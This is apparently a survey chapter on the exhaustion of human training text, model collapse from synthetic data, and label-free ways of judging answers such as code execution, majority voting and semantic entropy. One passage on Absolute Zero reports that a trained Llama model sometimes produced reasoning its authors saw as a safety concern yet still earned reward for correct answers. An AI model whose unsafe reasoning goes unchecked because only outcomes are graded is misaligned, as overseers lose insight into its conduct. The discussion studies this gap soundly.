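Later experiments found that repeating text too many times can make a model worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on the number of passes. The loss on new text fell, then rose as the model began overfitting, or learning the particular training text at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen this, and left most of the overfitted runs out when they fitted their formula.

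A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, so adding parameters did not solve the problem. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also finds that larger models overfit faster, and adds to the scaling law a penalty that grows with model size and the number of passes over the data.

These results matter more for the years after exhaustion than for the date. At exhaustion, the forecast implies a model with 20 trillion parameters and about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text, or five tokens per parameter, whereas Kim and colleagues had fewer than one. The first few passes over the text also seem safe, since Villalobos and colleagues take the 2023 experiments to show that repeating it several times doesn't make the model much worse. If repetition multiplied the effective supply of text by two instead of about four, the text would run out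 nine months sooner.

Better training methods could push the date later. Weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero, makes it harder for the model to memorise its training text. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the standard amount, and with that change the loss kept falling as they added parameters. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, strong weight decay removed about 70% of the overfitting.

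Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the standard method, even with unlimited compute and repetition, would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best combination. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but they could train one small model to imitate eight and keep 83% of the benefit. A fivefold gain at full scale would delay the date the text runs out by almost two years.

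The main experiment used 200 million tokens, and the web has 500,000 times as many usable tokens, about 100 trillion. Only a fitted trend supports the claim that the gain continues with more text. Training time could also be a limit. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that the results depend on batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its parameters. The best settings can require so many sequential adjustments that training would take too long to be practical.

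### Blocked pages and machine-written pages

The forecast assumes that developers can collect any page in Google's index, but websites can block crawlers, the programs that download pages automatically, or charge for access. Fortune (2024) reported that by June 2024 technology companies were signing deals for text from Reddit and news organisations. Companies that pay can still use the text, so the exhaustion date could come later for richer developers.

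There is little good evidence on how much text developers have lost. *The Data Wall*, an unsigned online chapter, cites figures from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. Growth in AI crawling reportedly fell from 32% in April 2025 to 4% in July, and the chapter attributes the fall to publishers blocking crawlers. But growth can slow for other reasons, and traffic figures do not show how much usable text publishers blocked.

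If sites blocked access to half of the usable text, the date would come forward by less than ten months. If they blocked 90%, it would come forward by 2.6 years. Blocking mainly affects new pages, because developers keep the copies they have already made and anyone can still download the older pages in Common Crawl.

Text written by AI also reduces the supply of human text. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-writing detector on about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, collected between 2021 and July 2026. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or heavily edited them. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was more than a third; The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of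 AI generation* (2026) puts it at 35%.

The detector produces both false positives and false negatives. It flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so false positives may account for one of the ten percentage points. In early 2026, the share was about 9% on .com addresses, 5% on .org, and 1% on .edu and .gov.

Removing a tenth of the stock would bring the exhaustion date forward by less than two months. The loss would be smaller if developers' quality filters already discard much of that text. AI-written text would also have only a slight effect on growth. If the web grew by 10% a year, the top of the forecast's range, and AI wrote 35% of the new text, human text would grow by 6.5% a year.

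Telling human writing from model output is the harder problem. Removing every suspicious page also discards some human writing, while keeping them all means training partly on the output of earlier models, which can gradually erode rare and varied content. The study counts pages rather than tokens and covers only English, so the machine-written share of all text could be higher or lower than its figures suggest.

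### Private text, images and video

A developer would need access to all private text to delay exhaustion by the full year and a half, and none has it. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, so it could gain a great deal from changing its own rules, while a company with no social network would gain nothing. Fortune reported in 2024 that a shortage would pressure companies to use emails and text messages. Villalobos and colleagues also mention people's messages to chatbots, which the developers of popular chatbots already receive.

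How much images and video would add to the stock of training data depends on how many text tokens they are counted as. Epoch AI's 2024 estimates count each image, and each second of video, as about 30 tokens. At that rate, adding the world's images and videos to the raw stock of web text would make it about four times as large. Growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, training sets would use up the extra data in about 20 months.

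Epoch AI was more optimistic in 2025, when it estimated that images, video and audio might increase the public stock tenfold or more, enough for pretraining sets to keep growing until 2030. It acknowledged that nobody knows how to compare images with text. The figure of 30 tokens per image is an estimate of how many a program might use to encode it, and a model may learn much less about law or chemistry from a holiday photograph than from 30 tokens of a textbook. Models were also worse at answering questions about images than about text.

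Other kinds of data exist in far larger quantities than text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a forecast that by 2025 the world would produce between 2 million and 40 million terabytes of genetic data each year, while the plain text in Google's index comes to about 1,750 terabytes. The forecast of when text will run out leaves genetic data out because developers have not shown that training on gene sequences makes a model better at language.

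### Whether the text has already run out

Some prominent people in the field think the shortage has arrived. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Elon Musk's claim that AI companies have exhausted all human data for training, and notes that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has said the world has reached "peak data". Such remarks can mean that developers have used all the available text at least once, or that more text would no longer improve models.

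The first claim may be nearly true of the text that is easiest to get. If 20% of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens is worth keeping, as in the 2024 forecast, the archive contains about 26 trillion good tokens, fewer than DeepSeek used in 2026. DeepSeek may have repeated some text or added other sources, so it has not necessarily used up the archive, but a developer relying on Common Crawl alone would be close to the limit. Google's index holds about four times as much text as Common Crawl. The published training sets are much smaller than that index, and the sizes of the largest unpublished ones are unknown.

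None of this shows that more text has stopped helping. Epoch AI's forecast cannot show it either, because it compares the size of training sets with the stock of public human text and does not measure how much the last trillion tokens contributed. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, more text always reduces the loss, but by less each time. A developer with plenty of unused text may therefore still prefer to spend its money elsewhere.

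GPT-5 fits that explanation. OpenAI chose a smaller training run when post-training offered a larger gain for each dollar, which would have been sensible even with unlimited text. Results from GPT-4.5, the model before it, suggest that pretraining still worked. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow used Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and tmychow found that it did at least as well as the trend predicted.

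The comparison is informal and measures the effect of compute as a whole. A tenfold increase in compute allows a larger model, more training text or both, and without OpenAI's figures for GPT-4.5, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from the text.

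## From a shortage of text to a shortage of labels

The forecast about the supply of text connects to label-free methods of judging answers through generated training data. Human text grows too slowly for the training sets that developers want, so they generate text with models. Generated text improves a model only if developers remove the bad part, so they have to judge its quality, often on questions that come without answers.

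Elon Musk made most of this argument in a livestream that TRT World covered. He said companies would have to supplement human text with essays that a model writes and then grades. He called this challenging because it is hard to know whether the model's answer is real or hallucinated (made up).

### Generating the missing text

The forecast gives good reason to expect human text to fall behind demand, since it projects that the web will grow by at most 10% a year while training sets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year. Models can write enough to fill the gap. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI alone was generating 100 billion words a day. That is 36.5 trillion words a year, or about 46 trillion tokens, which is more than the 33 trillion in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set.

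People could not check that much text by hand. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every day gets through about 44 million words a year, so reading OpenAI's yearly output would take more than 800,000 such readers.

Villalobos and colleagues consider generated text one of the most promising ways around the shortage, but they describe the evidence as mixed. Training on it has shown promise in mathematics, programming and games, where outputs are relatively easy to verify. For example, AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems using only synthetic data. They found it less clear whether the approach would work for natural language.

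### Model collapse

If each model learns from the unfiltered output of the one before, quality can fall from generation to generation. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare content disappears first. Later, the models produce a narrow range of text that has little in common with the original data.

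Rare content would disappear even if every model learned the word frequencies in its training text perfectly. Suppose a word appears once in a corpus of a million words, and a model that has learned this frequency writes a million new words. The word has a 37% chance of not appearing in the new text, in which case the next model, trained on that text, cannot learn it. A word that appeared ten times has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of vanishing in one generation. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates that the time until models forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus.

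Real models add further errors, because they cannot represent every pattern exactly and training does not find the best possible parameters. Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Lower perplexity means that the model gives the real text a higher probability. They then had the model write a dataset the same size as the original, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process.

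Later generations still learned part of the task but predicted real articles less well. Their output shifted towards text that the first model rated as likely, though they also produced some that the first model would never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about something that "had been translated into more than 100" languages. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly.

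Generating the text with beam search may have sped up the loss. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing words at random, so it leaves out some rare wording before training begins.

### Keeping the human text

Developers have little reason to throw away their human text when they add generated text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared discarding earlier text with keeping it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a set of simple children's stories, had each model write a new set of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. The error on test stories rose with every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

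Adding data also makes the training set larger, which alone could explain the better result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore ran a third version, in which the training set grew just as fast but contained only generated stories. Performance still got worse, though more slowly.

They explain the difference with a simple model that fits a straight line to noisy data. Each round of generated data brings new noise. Under replacement, the noise affects the whole training set, so every round adds the same amount of error. If data accumulate, the new batch in round *i* is only 1/*i* of the total, and the squared error it adds is at most 1/*i*² as large as under replacement. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64. With a growing set of purely generated data, round *i* adds 1/*i*, and that sum grows slowly without limit.

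| Rounds | Old data replaced | Growing set, all generated | Generated data added to human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | at most 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | at most 1.6 |

The experiments were small, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "human" stories, so the original data lacked the full variety of human writing. Accumulation also worked less well for images. Models that generated faces still got slowly worse, and details such as glasses disappeared.

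*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* counts collapse as avoided if the error is bounded, meaning that models stop getting worse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. This stricter definition fits the forecast better, because developers want generated text to substitute for the human text they lack.

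Two theoretical results on how much synthetic data is safe seem to conflict because they address different problems. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, considers whether errors build up over generations and argues that keeping even 1% real data improves the outcome.

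Larger-scale experiments are less alarming than the 0.1% result. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) finds that one round of pretraining on synthetic data does not necessarily make a model worse, and criticises the earlier theory for relying on very simple models. Most of the benefit came from rephrased text, which a model produces by rewriting existing pages. Synthetic textbook-style text often did harm, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text.

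This is likely because a rephrased page takes its facts from a human author, while a model writing a textbook relies more on what it has already learned, including mistakes. So the claim that generated text needs heavy filtering is too strong for rephrased text. But rephrasing requires human text, so it gets more training data out of the existing stock without adding new subject matter.

Reviews from 2026 largely agree that the remedy for model collapse is to keep real human data in the training mix. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the standard mitigation, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. Keeping human data in the mix becomes harder once developers have used all the public human text. If training sets kept growing 2.4 times a year and developers filled the gap with generated text,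 human text would make up only about 7% of the tokens three years later, even counting repeated passes over it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result suggests that models could tolerate a falling share of human text, but nobody has tested this at full scale.

There is also little evidence on the long-term effects of different companies' models learning from one another's output, as *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) points out. Web pages written with AI come from many models, so a developer who collects them for training is already using output from other companies' models.

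### How good a filter has to be

Keeping human text limits the damage, but a developer who wants generated answers to improve a model must also raise the share that are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A filter that passes 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones leaves 54 right and 12 wrong, so 82% of the remaining answers are right. If the filter instead passes 80% of the wrong answers, it leaves 54 right and 32 wrong. It then removes 14 answers but raises the share that are right only from 60% to 63%.

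If *p* is the share of right answers before filtering, *r* the share of right answers that pass and *w* the share of wrong answers that pass, then:

share right after filtering = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

The calculation is easier with odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Filtering multiplies the odds by *r*/*w*. In the example, the odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. The better filter multiplies them by 3 and the worse one by about 1.1. For 99% of the kept answers to be right, a filter would need to multiply the odds by 66, for instance by passing 90% of the right answers and only 1.4% of the wrong ones.

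Filtering works less well on harder questions. If the model gets only 10% of them right, then 25% of the answers the filter keeps are correct, down from 82% in the earlier case. Yet new training data would be most valuable on hard questions.

The developer also cannot judge the filter by how many answers it passes. The better filter above passes 66 of the 100 answers. A filter that passes 70% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones also passes 66, but only 64% of those are right. The developer needs some labelled answers to tell the two filters apart.

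Even a perfect filter changes the mix of questions. Suppose the model gets 90% right on 50 easy questions and 30% right on 50 hard ones, which again makes 60% overall. A filter that removes every wrong answer keeps 45 easy questions and 15 hard ones, so the hard ones fall from half of the data to a quarter. Repeated over several generations, this could narrow what a model knows, much as model collapse does.

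Researchers often avoid the problem by using an outside judge. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) has models generate a large bank of questions in each round, selects some, and gets answers from what it calls a strong verified labeler. It then trains the same base model on all the verified data so far. This combines accumulation with a reliable source of answers, so it works only where a developer has one.

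Without labels, a developer can treat the model's most frequent answer as the correct one, as *TTRL* (2025) does in training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways this can go wrong. The most frequent answer in a small sample may differ from that in a large one, which can be fixed by drawing more samples. But the model's most frequent answer may also be wrong no matter how many samples are drawn, and this error is generally impossible to detect without outside information.

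### Letting a computer check the answers

For some tasks, a computer can easily provide the outside information. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model writes its own programming exercises and the answers come from running Python code, so nobody has to write questions or labels.

Each exercise consists of a program, an input and an output. Take a program that removes duplicates from a list and adds up what remains. Given the list 2, 2, 5, it returns 7. The model can practise on this exercise in three ways:

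- It sees the program and the input and predicts the output, 7.
- It sees the program and the output and finds an input that works. The list 3, 4 counts as correct too, because Python runs the program on it and gets 7.
- It sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description and writes the program. Python tests the result on other pairs that the model has not seen, so a program that merely lists the visible answers fails.

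The same model acts as proposer and solver. As proposer, it writes a program and an input after seeing some earlier exercises. Python runs the program to get the output and rejects programs that crash or use certain risky packages. It also runs each program twice and rejects any whose output changes, since a program with random output has no single right answer. As solver, the model attempts the exercises and earns 1 point for each correct answer.

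The proposer gets no reward if the solver always or never succeeds, because the exercise is then too easy or too hard to learn from. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate. It is 0.75 for an exercise that the solver gets right in 2 of 8 attempts, and 0.125 for one it gets right in 7 of 8. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest exercises that the solver ever gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

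The table compares their best 7-billion-parameter model with its starting point and with three systems that other researchers trained on human-curated examples. Scores are average percentages on three programming tests and six mathematics tests, and the last column is the mean of those two averages.

| Model | Curated examples | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, the starting point | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
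| Absolute Zero | none | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1-12k | 12,000 programming | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| ORZ | 57,000 mathematics | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 mathematics and programming | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Absolute Zero used no curated examples and had the highest overall score. It only narrowly beat CodeR1-12k in programming, and ORZ and PRIME-Zero did better in mathematics. The systems also started from different versions of Qwen2.5-7B, so the training method does not explain all of the differences.

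The gains depended heavily on the starting model. The overall score rose by 5.7 points for the Coder model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. Llama 3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from a method that used human-written questions.

All these models had been pretrained on enormous amounts of human text, so "zero data" refers only to the reinforcement learning. Absolute Zero shows how to train without labels on one kind of task, but it does not replace the text needed for pretraining.

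In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) examined whether the method teaches a model to solve new problems. The trained 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models solved more problems than the originals when given a few attempts at each, but slightly fewer when given many, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. Training seems to have made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. Chae and colleagues argue that training cannot do more than this, because the reward can only strengthen solutions that the model produces at least some of the time.

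They found that the proposed exercises got harder during training. They also tried rewarding exercises that the solver got right half the time, but this lowered accuracy by 2%.

He and colleagues give other examples of tasks that are hard to do but easy to check. Finding a formula for an integral takes skill, but a computer can test a proposed formula by evaluating it at several points. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, while Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can verify one in seconds. He and colleagues emphasise that such checks do not become less reliable as the model improves, unlike rewards based on the model's own confidence. Their own test with arithmetic puzzles, in which the model does the checking, belongs with the methods that train a model on its own judgements.

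### Rewards from unlabelled text

Ordinary text can also supply a check, because it contains the words that the model has to predict. RPT, a method described by He and colleagues, lets a model reason before predicting the next token and rewards it if the prediction matches the text. A related method, RLP, rewards the reasoning according to how much it raises the probability of the actual next token. If the model gives that token a probability of 20% without reasoning and 60% with it, the reasoning earns a positive reward.

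These methods work in subjects where Python cannot check the answers, such as history or law. However, the reward measures whether the model predicted what somebody wrote, and the writer may have been wrong. The text also contains only one continuation, when several may be good. Nemotron-CrossThink instead turns questions and answers from the web into multiple-choice questions that a program can mark, but the marking can be no more accurate than the web pages.

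He and colleagues argue that such rewards can keep growing because the quantity and diversity of available text is "effectively unbounded". This conflicts with the forecast, which puts the distinct usable text on the public web at about 100 trillion tokens. If the forecast is right, rewards from human text will hit the same limit as pretraining.

Reinforcement learning may still be a long way from the limit. Post-training of the Olmo 3 models used 45 billion tokens, and 100 trillion would be more than 2,000 times as many. But the model will already have learned to predict much of that text during pretraining. It is uncertain how much more it can learn by reasoning about familiar text, and "effectively unbounded" is accurate only if it can learn a lot more.

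### What the checks leave out

Absolute Zero covers only programs that always give the same output for the same input, because programs with random results are harder to check. Even for these programs, Python checks only the answer. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B, the model occasionally wrote reasoning that they considered a safety concern, but a correct answer would still have earned the reward.

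Formal proofs have a similar gap. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means the same as the original problem in ordinary language.

Many tasks have no such check. A program can count the words in a summary, but it cannot establish whether the summary is fair. It also cannot test a medical diagnosis, a historical explanation or legal advice by running it. Some of these tasks eventually get an answer, as when a forecast comes true or a patient recovers, but the answers come too late or too rarely for large-scale training.

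Training on checkable tasks might also improve performance on tasks that can't be checked. Absolute Zero was trained only on programming tasks, yet its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, while other systems trained on programming gained 0.65 points on average. But mathematics is close to programming and the tests had exact answers, so the result is little evidence that such training would improve essays or diagnoses.

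These uncovered tasks are where label-free estimates would be most useful, but many label-free methods have trouble with them too. He and colleagues note that voting works well in mathematics because answers have a clear format, while many general tasks offer no good way to decide whether two answers agree. It is hard to say, for example, which of ten essays on the causes of a war give the same answer. Voting is therefore most naturally used for questions that have short answers but that no program can check, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list.

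### When the labels are wrong

Developers who have labels cannot always rely on them. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of real software problems, with tests that check whether a model's code solves them. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that models often failed. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

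That is about 16% of the whole collection, even if every unaudited problem is sound. The share of faulty problems in the whole collection is probably lower than 59.4%, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models tended to fail, and faulty tests cause some failures. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a correct answer could come from memory.

Such errors affect the evaluation of label-free methods. If a method rates a solution as correct and the benchmark rejects it, the method is usually marked wrong, even though the test may be at fault. Faulty labels can also make a good filter score poorly, or lead a developer to choose a filter that has learned the benchmark's mistakes.

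### How much depends on the forecast

Researchers who work without labels mostly give reasons other than a shortage of text. He et al. and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* both cite the difficulty of getting labels. *MS-TTRL* (2026) describes training on majority votes as a method for settings where ground-truth answers or reliable outside rewards are unavailable.

*Absolute Zero* cites the forecast to support a different claim, that developers may not be able to keep relying on questions and answers curated by experts. Zhao and colleagues mention the shortage of pretraining text as a similar problem. They add that a system that surpasses human intelligence may learn little from human-written tasks.

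The forecast has a more direct role in research on synthetic data. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) argues that demand for text exceeds the supply, so developers turn to generated text, which can cause model collapse. The paper proposes filters to prevent this. Its introduction shows how researchers justify the method, but a company might adopt it for another reason.

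A shortage of text would give developers more generated material to judge, which would increase their need for label-free methods. The effect would be smaller if they relied on rephrasing existing text, trained models to learn more from each token, or concentrated on tasks that a computer can check.

The need for labels does not depend on the forecast. Developers began spending much more on post-training in late 2024, when published training sets were far smaller than the estimated stock of text. That raised the demand for trustworthy answers years before the forecast's median date of 2028.

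## Estimating quality from one model's agreement with itself

A developer who has one model, a set of questions and no answer key can ask each question several times and compare the replies. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used repeated replies to make a model's answers more accurate. They also noticed that they could judge how far to trust an answer by how much the replies agreed, and later researchers have tried to estimate quality from this agreement.

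### Taking the most frequent answer

A language model can give different replies to the same question because a program draws each token at random, using the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so the replies are nearly identical and their agreement doesn't indicate quality.

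Wang and colleagues had models write out their reasoning before each answer. They drew 40 solutions per question, ignored the reasoning and took the most frequent final answer. One question asked how far a cyclist rode between two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When it always took the most probable token, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

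The method relies on different lines of correct reasoning reaching the same answer, while mistakes lead to various wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of UL2, a much weaker model with 20 billion parameters, from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples, which capture most of the gain.

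The arithmetic is simplest for questions with two options. Suppose that each sample is right with a probability of 60%, independently of the others. A majority of five samples is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If each sample is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 32%. With 41 samples, voting is right about 90% of the time in the 60% case and 10% in the 40% case. Voting therefore strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. On a test split evenly between these two kinds of question, voting leaves the overall accuracy at 50%.

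With more than two options, the right answer can win a vote without a majority. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and three wrong answers 20% of the time each, the most common answer in a large enough sample will almost always be right. Voting can therefore help a model that is usually wrong, as UL2 was.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability PaLM assigned to the solution, adjusted for length. Accuracy was 74.1%, about the same as with equal votes, because PaLM gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities.

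### From agreement to accuracy

On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that answers with more agreement were more often right. Turning agreement into an estimate of accuracy takes an assumption about how a model makes its mistakes. The simplest is that every question has two options and that the model answers each question correctly with the same probability *p*. Two samples agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement, *a*, is:

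*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (1 ± √(2*a* − 1)) ÷ 2

If two samples agree on 68% of the questions, the square root is 0.6 and *p* is either 0.8 or 0.2, because a model that is right 80% of the time agrees with itself as often as one that is wrong 80% of the time. A developer would normally choose 0.8, assuming the model does better than guessing.

Even with that assumption, the formula is wrong if some questions are harder than others. If a model is always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, any two of its samples agree, so *a* is 1 and the formula estimates its accuracy as 100%.

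The size of the error depends on how much the probability of a right answer varies between questions. If that probability has an average of *m* and a variance of *v*, then:

*a* = *m*² + (1 − *m*)² + 2*v*

The formula for *p* treats the extra agreement, 2*v*, as a sign of accuracy. The table shows four invented models, each with a true accuracy of 80%.

| How often the model is right | Agreement between two samples | Estimated accuracy |
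|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time on every question | 68% | 80% |
| 90% on half the questions, 70% on the other half | 70% | 82% |
| 95% on four fifths, 20% on the rest | 86% | 92% |
| Always on four fifths, never on the rest | 100% | 100% |

Small differences in difficulty between questions have little effect on the estimate. The estimate is badly wrong when the model favours a wrong answer on some questions, and the agreement rate alone does not show how many such questions there are.

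Having more than two options reduces the ambiguity, because scattered wrong answers rarely match. If wrong answers never matched, *a* would equal *p*², and 68% agreement would mean 82% accuracy. But a wrong answer that the model keeps repeating still inflates the estimate, as it does with two options.

Agreement puts an upper limit on accuracy, whatever the number of options. On any question, the right answer cannot appear more often than the most frequent answer. So if the most frequent answer makes up 60% of the replies on average, at most 60% of all replies are right. Low agreement therefore proves that many replies are wrong. Accuracy can be anywhere from zero to that limit, so high agreement doesn't show that the replies are right.

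### Mean confidence

A developer can also treat the share of replies that match the most frequent one as a confidence score. If the scores are calibrated, the average score equals the model's accuracy. For example, 50 answers with a score of 0.9 and 50 with a score of 0.6 should include 45 + 30 = 75 right answers.

Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA Diamond was part of a larger study that shows how poorly calibrated real scores can be. Students on a graduate course collected 265,000 replies from three GPT-4.1 models. GPQA questions have four options, while the other test, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), asks for a whole number from 0 to 999. In the table, accuracy is the share of questions on which the most frequent reply was right.

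| Model | GPQA agreement | GPQA accuracy | AIME agreement | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 39% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 46% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning | 79% | 58% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 46% | 17% |

Mean agreement overestimated accuracy in every case, by 16 to 41 percentage points. The correlation between agreement on a question and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. It was higher on AIME, where a model is less likely to repeat the same wrong answer by chance.

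When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's replies to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% across all GPQA questions. High agreement was therefore almost no indication that an answer was right. Ding suggests that post-training may be responsible, since it can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but the data don't identify the cause.

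A labelled sample can correct the scores for similar questions, but the same correction may not work for other questions. On GPQA, GPT-4.1's mean agreement was 41 points higher than its accuracy. Subtracting 41 points from its 46% agreement on AIME would give an estimated accuracy of 5%, but its true accuracy was 17%.

Asking the model how confident it is did not work clearly better than measuring its agreement with itself. On 50 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence had a correlation of 0.21 with correctness, compared with 0.31 for agreement, but with so few questions the difference could be chance. Ding also combined agreement with two other confidence signals by averaging their ranks, which cut the calibration error from 0.30 to 0.13. This improvement may be a coincidence, because ranks scaled from 0 to 1 always average about a half, and GPT-4.1 mini gets about half of the GPQA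 questions right.

### Grouping replies by meaning

Exact matching would count "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three different answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) solve this by sorting the replies into groups with the same meaning. Two replies go in the same group if a language model or a smaller specialised program judges that each implies the other.

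They then calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely the replies spread over the groups. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a simple version that needs only the share of replies in each group, *p*ₖ:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

The semantic entropy of ten replies is 0 if they all mean the same thing and 2.30 if they all mean different things. It also depends on how the minority replies are spread. When seven replies share one meaning, the entropy is 0.61 if the other three share a second meaning and 0.94 if those three all differ from each other, although the most common answer has a 70% share in both cases.

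Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and tasks, with questions from trivia, biology, mathematics and Google searches. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Semantic entropy reached 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.687 for a classifier they trained on labelled answers.

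The grouping can also be wrong. A model that was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups and so reported uncertainty, although both replies were right.

Longer texts need more steps, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and they measured the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The method works for essays to the extent that they consist of separate facts, but it doesn't measure whether an essay is balanced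 or well argued.

Sampling ten replies to every question takes a lot of compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces the compute needed by using a small predictor to estimate the semantic entropy from the model's internal state.

### Errors that a model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch wrong answers that change arbitrarily. For instance, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one attempt and answer KRAS G12D on the next. They state that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

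Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common self-consistent errors are. They took a model's most probable answer to each question and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more samples. The error counted as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

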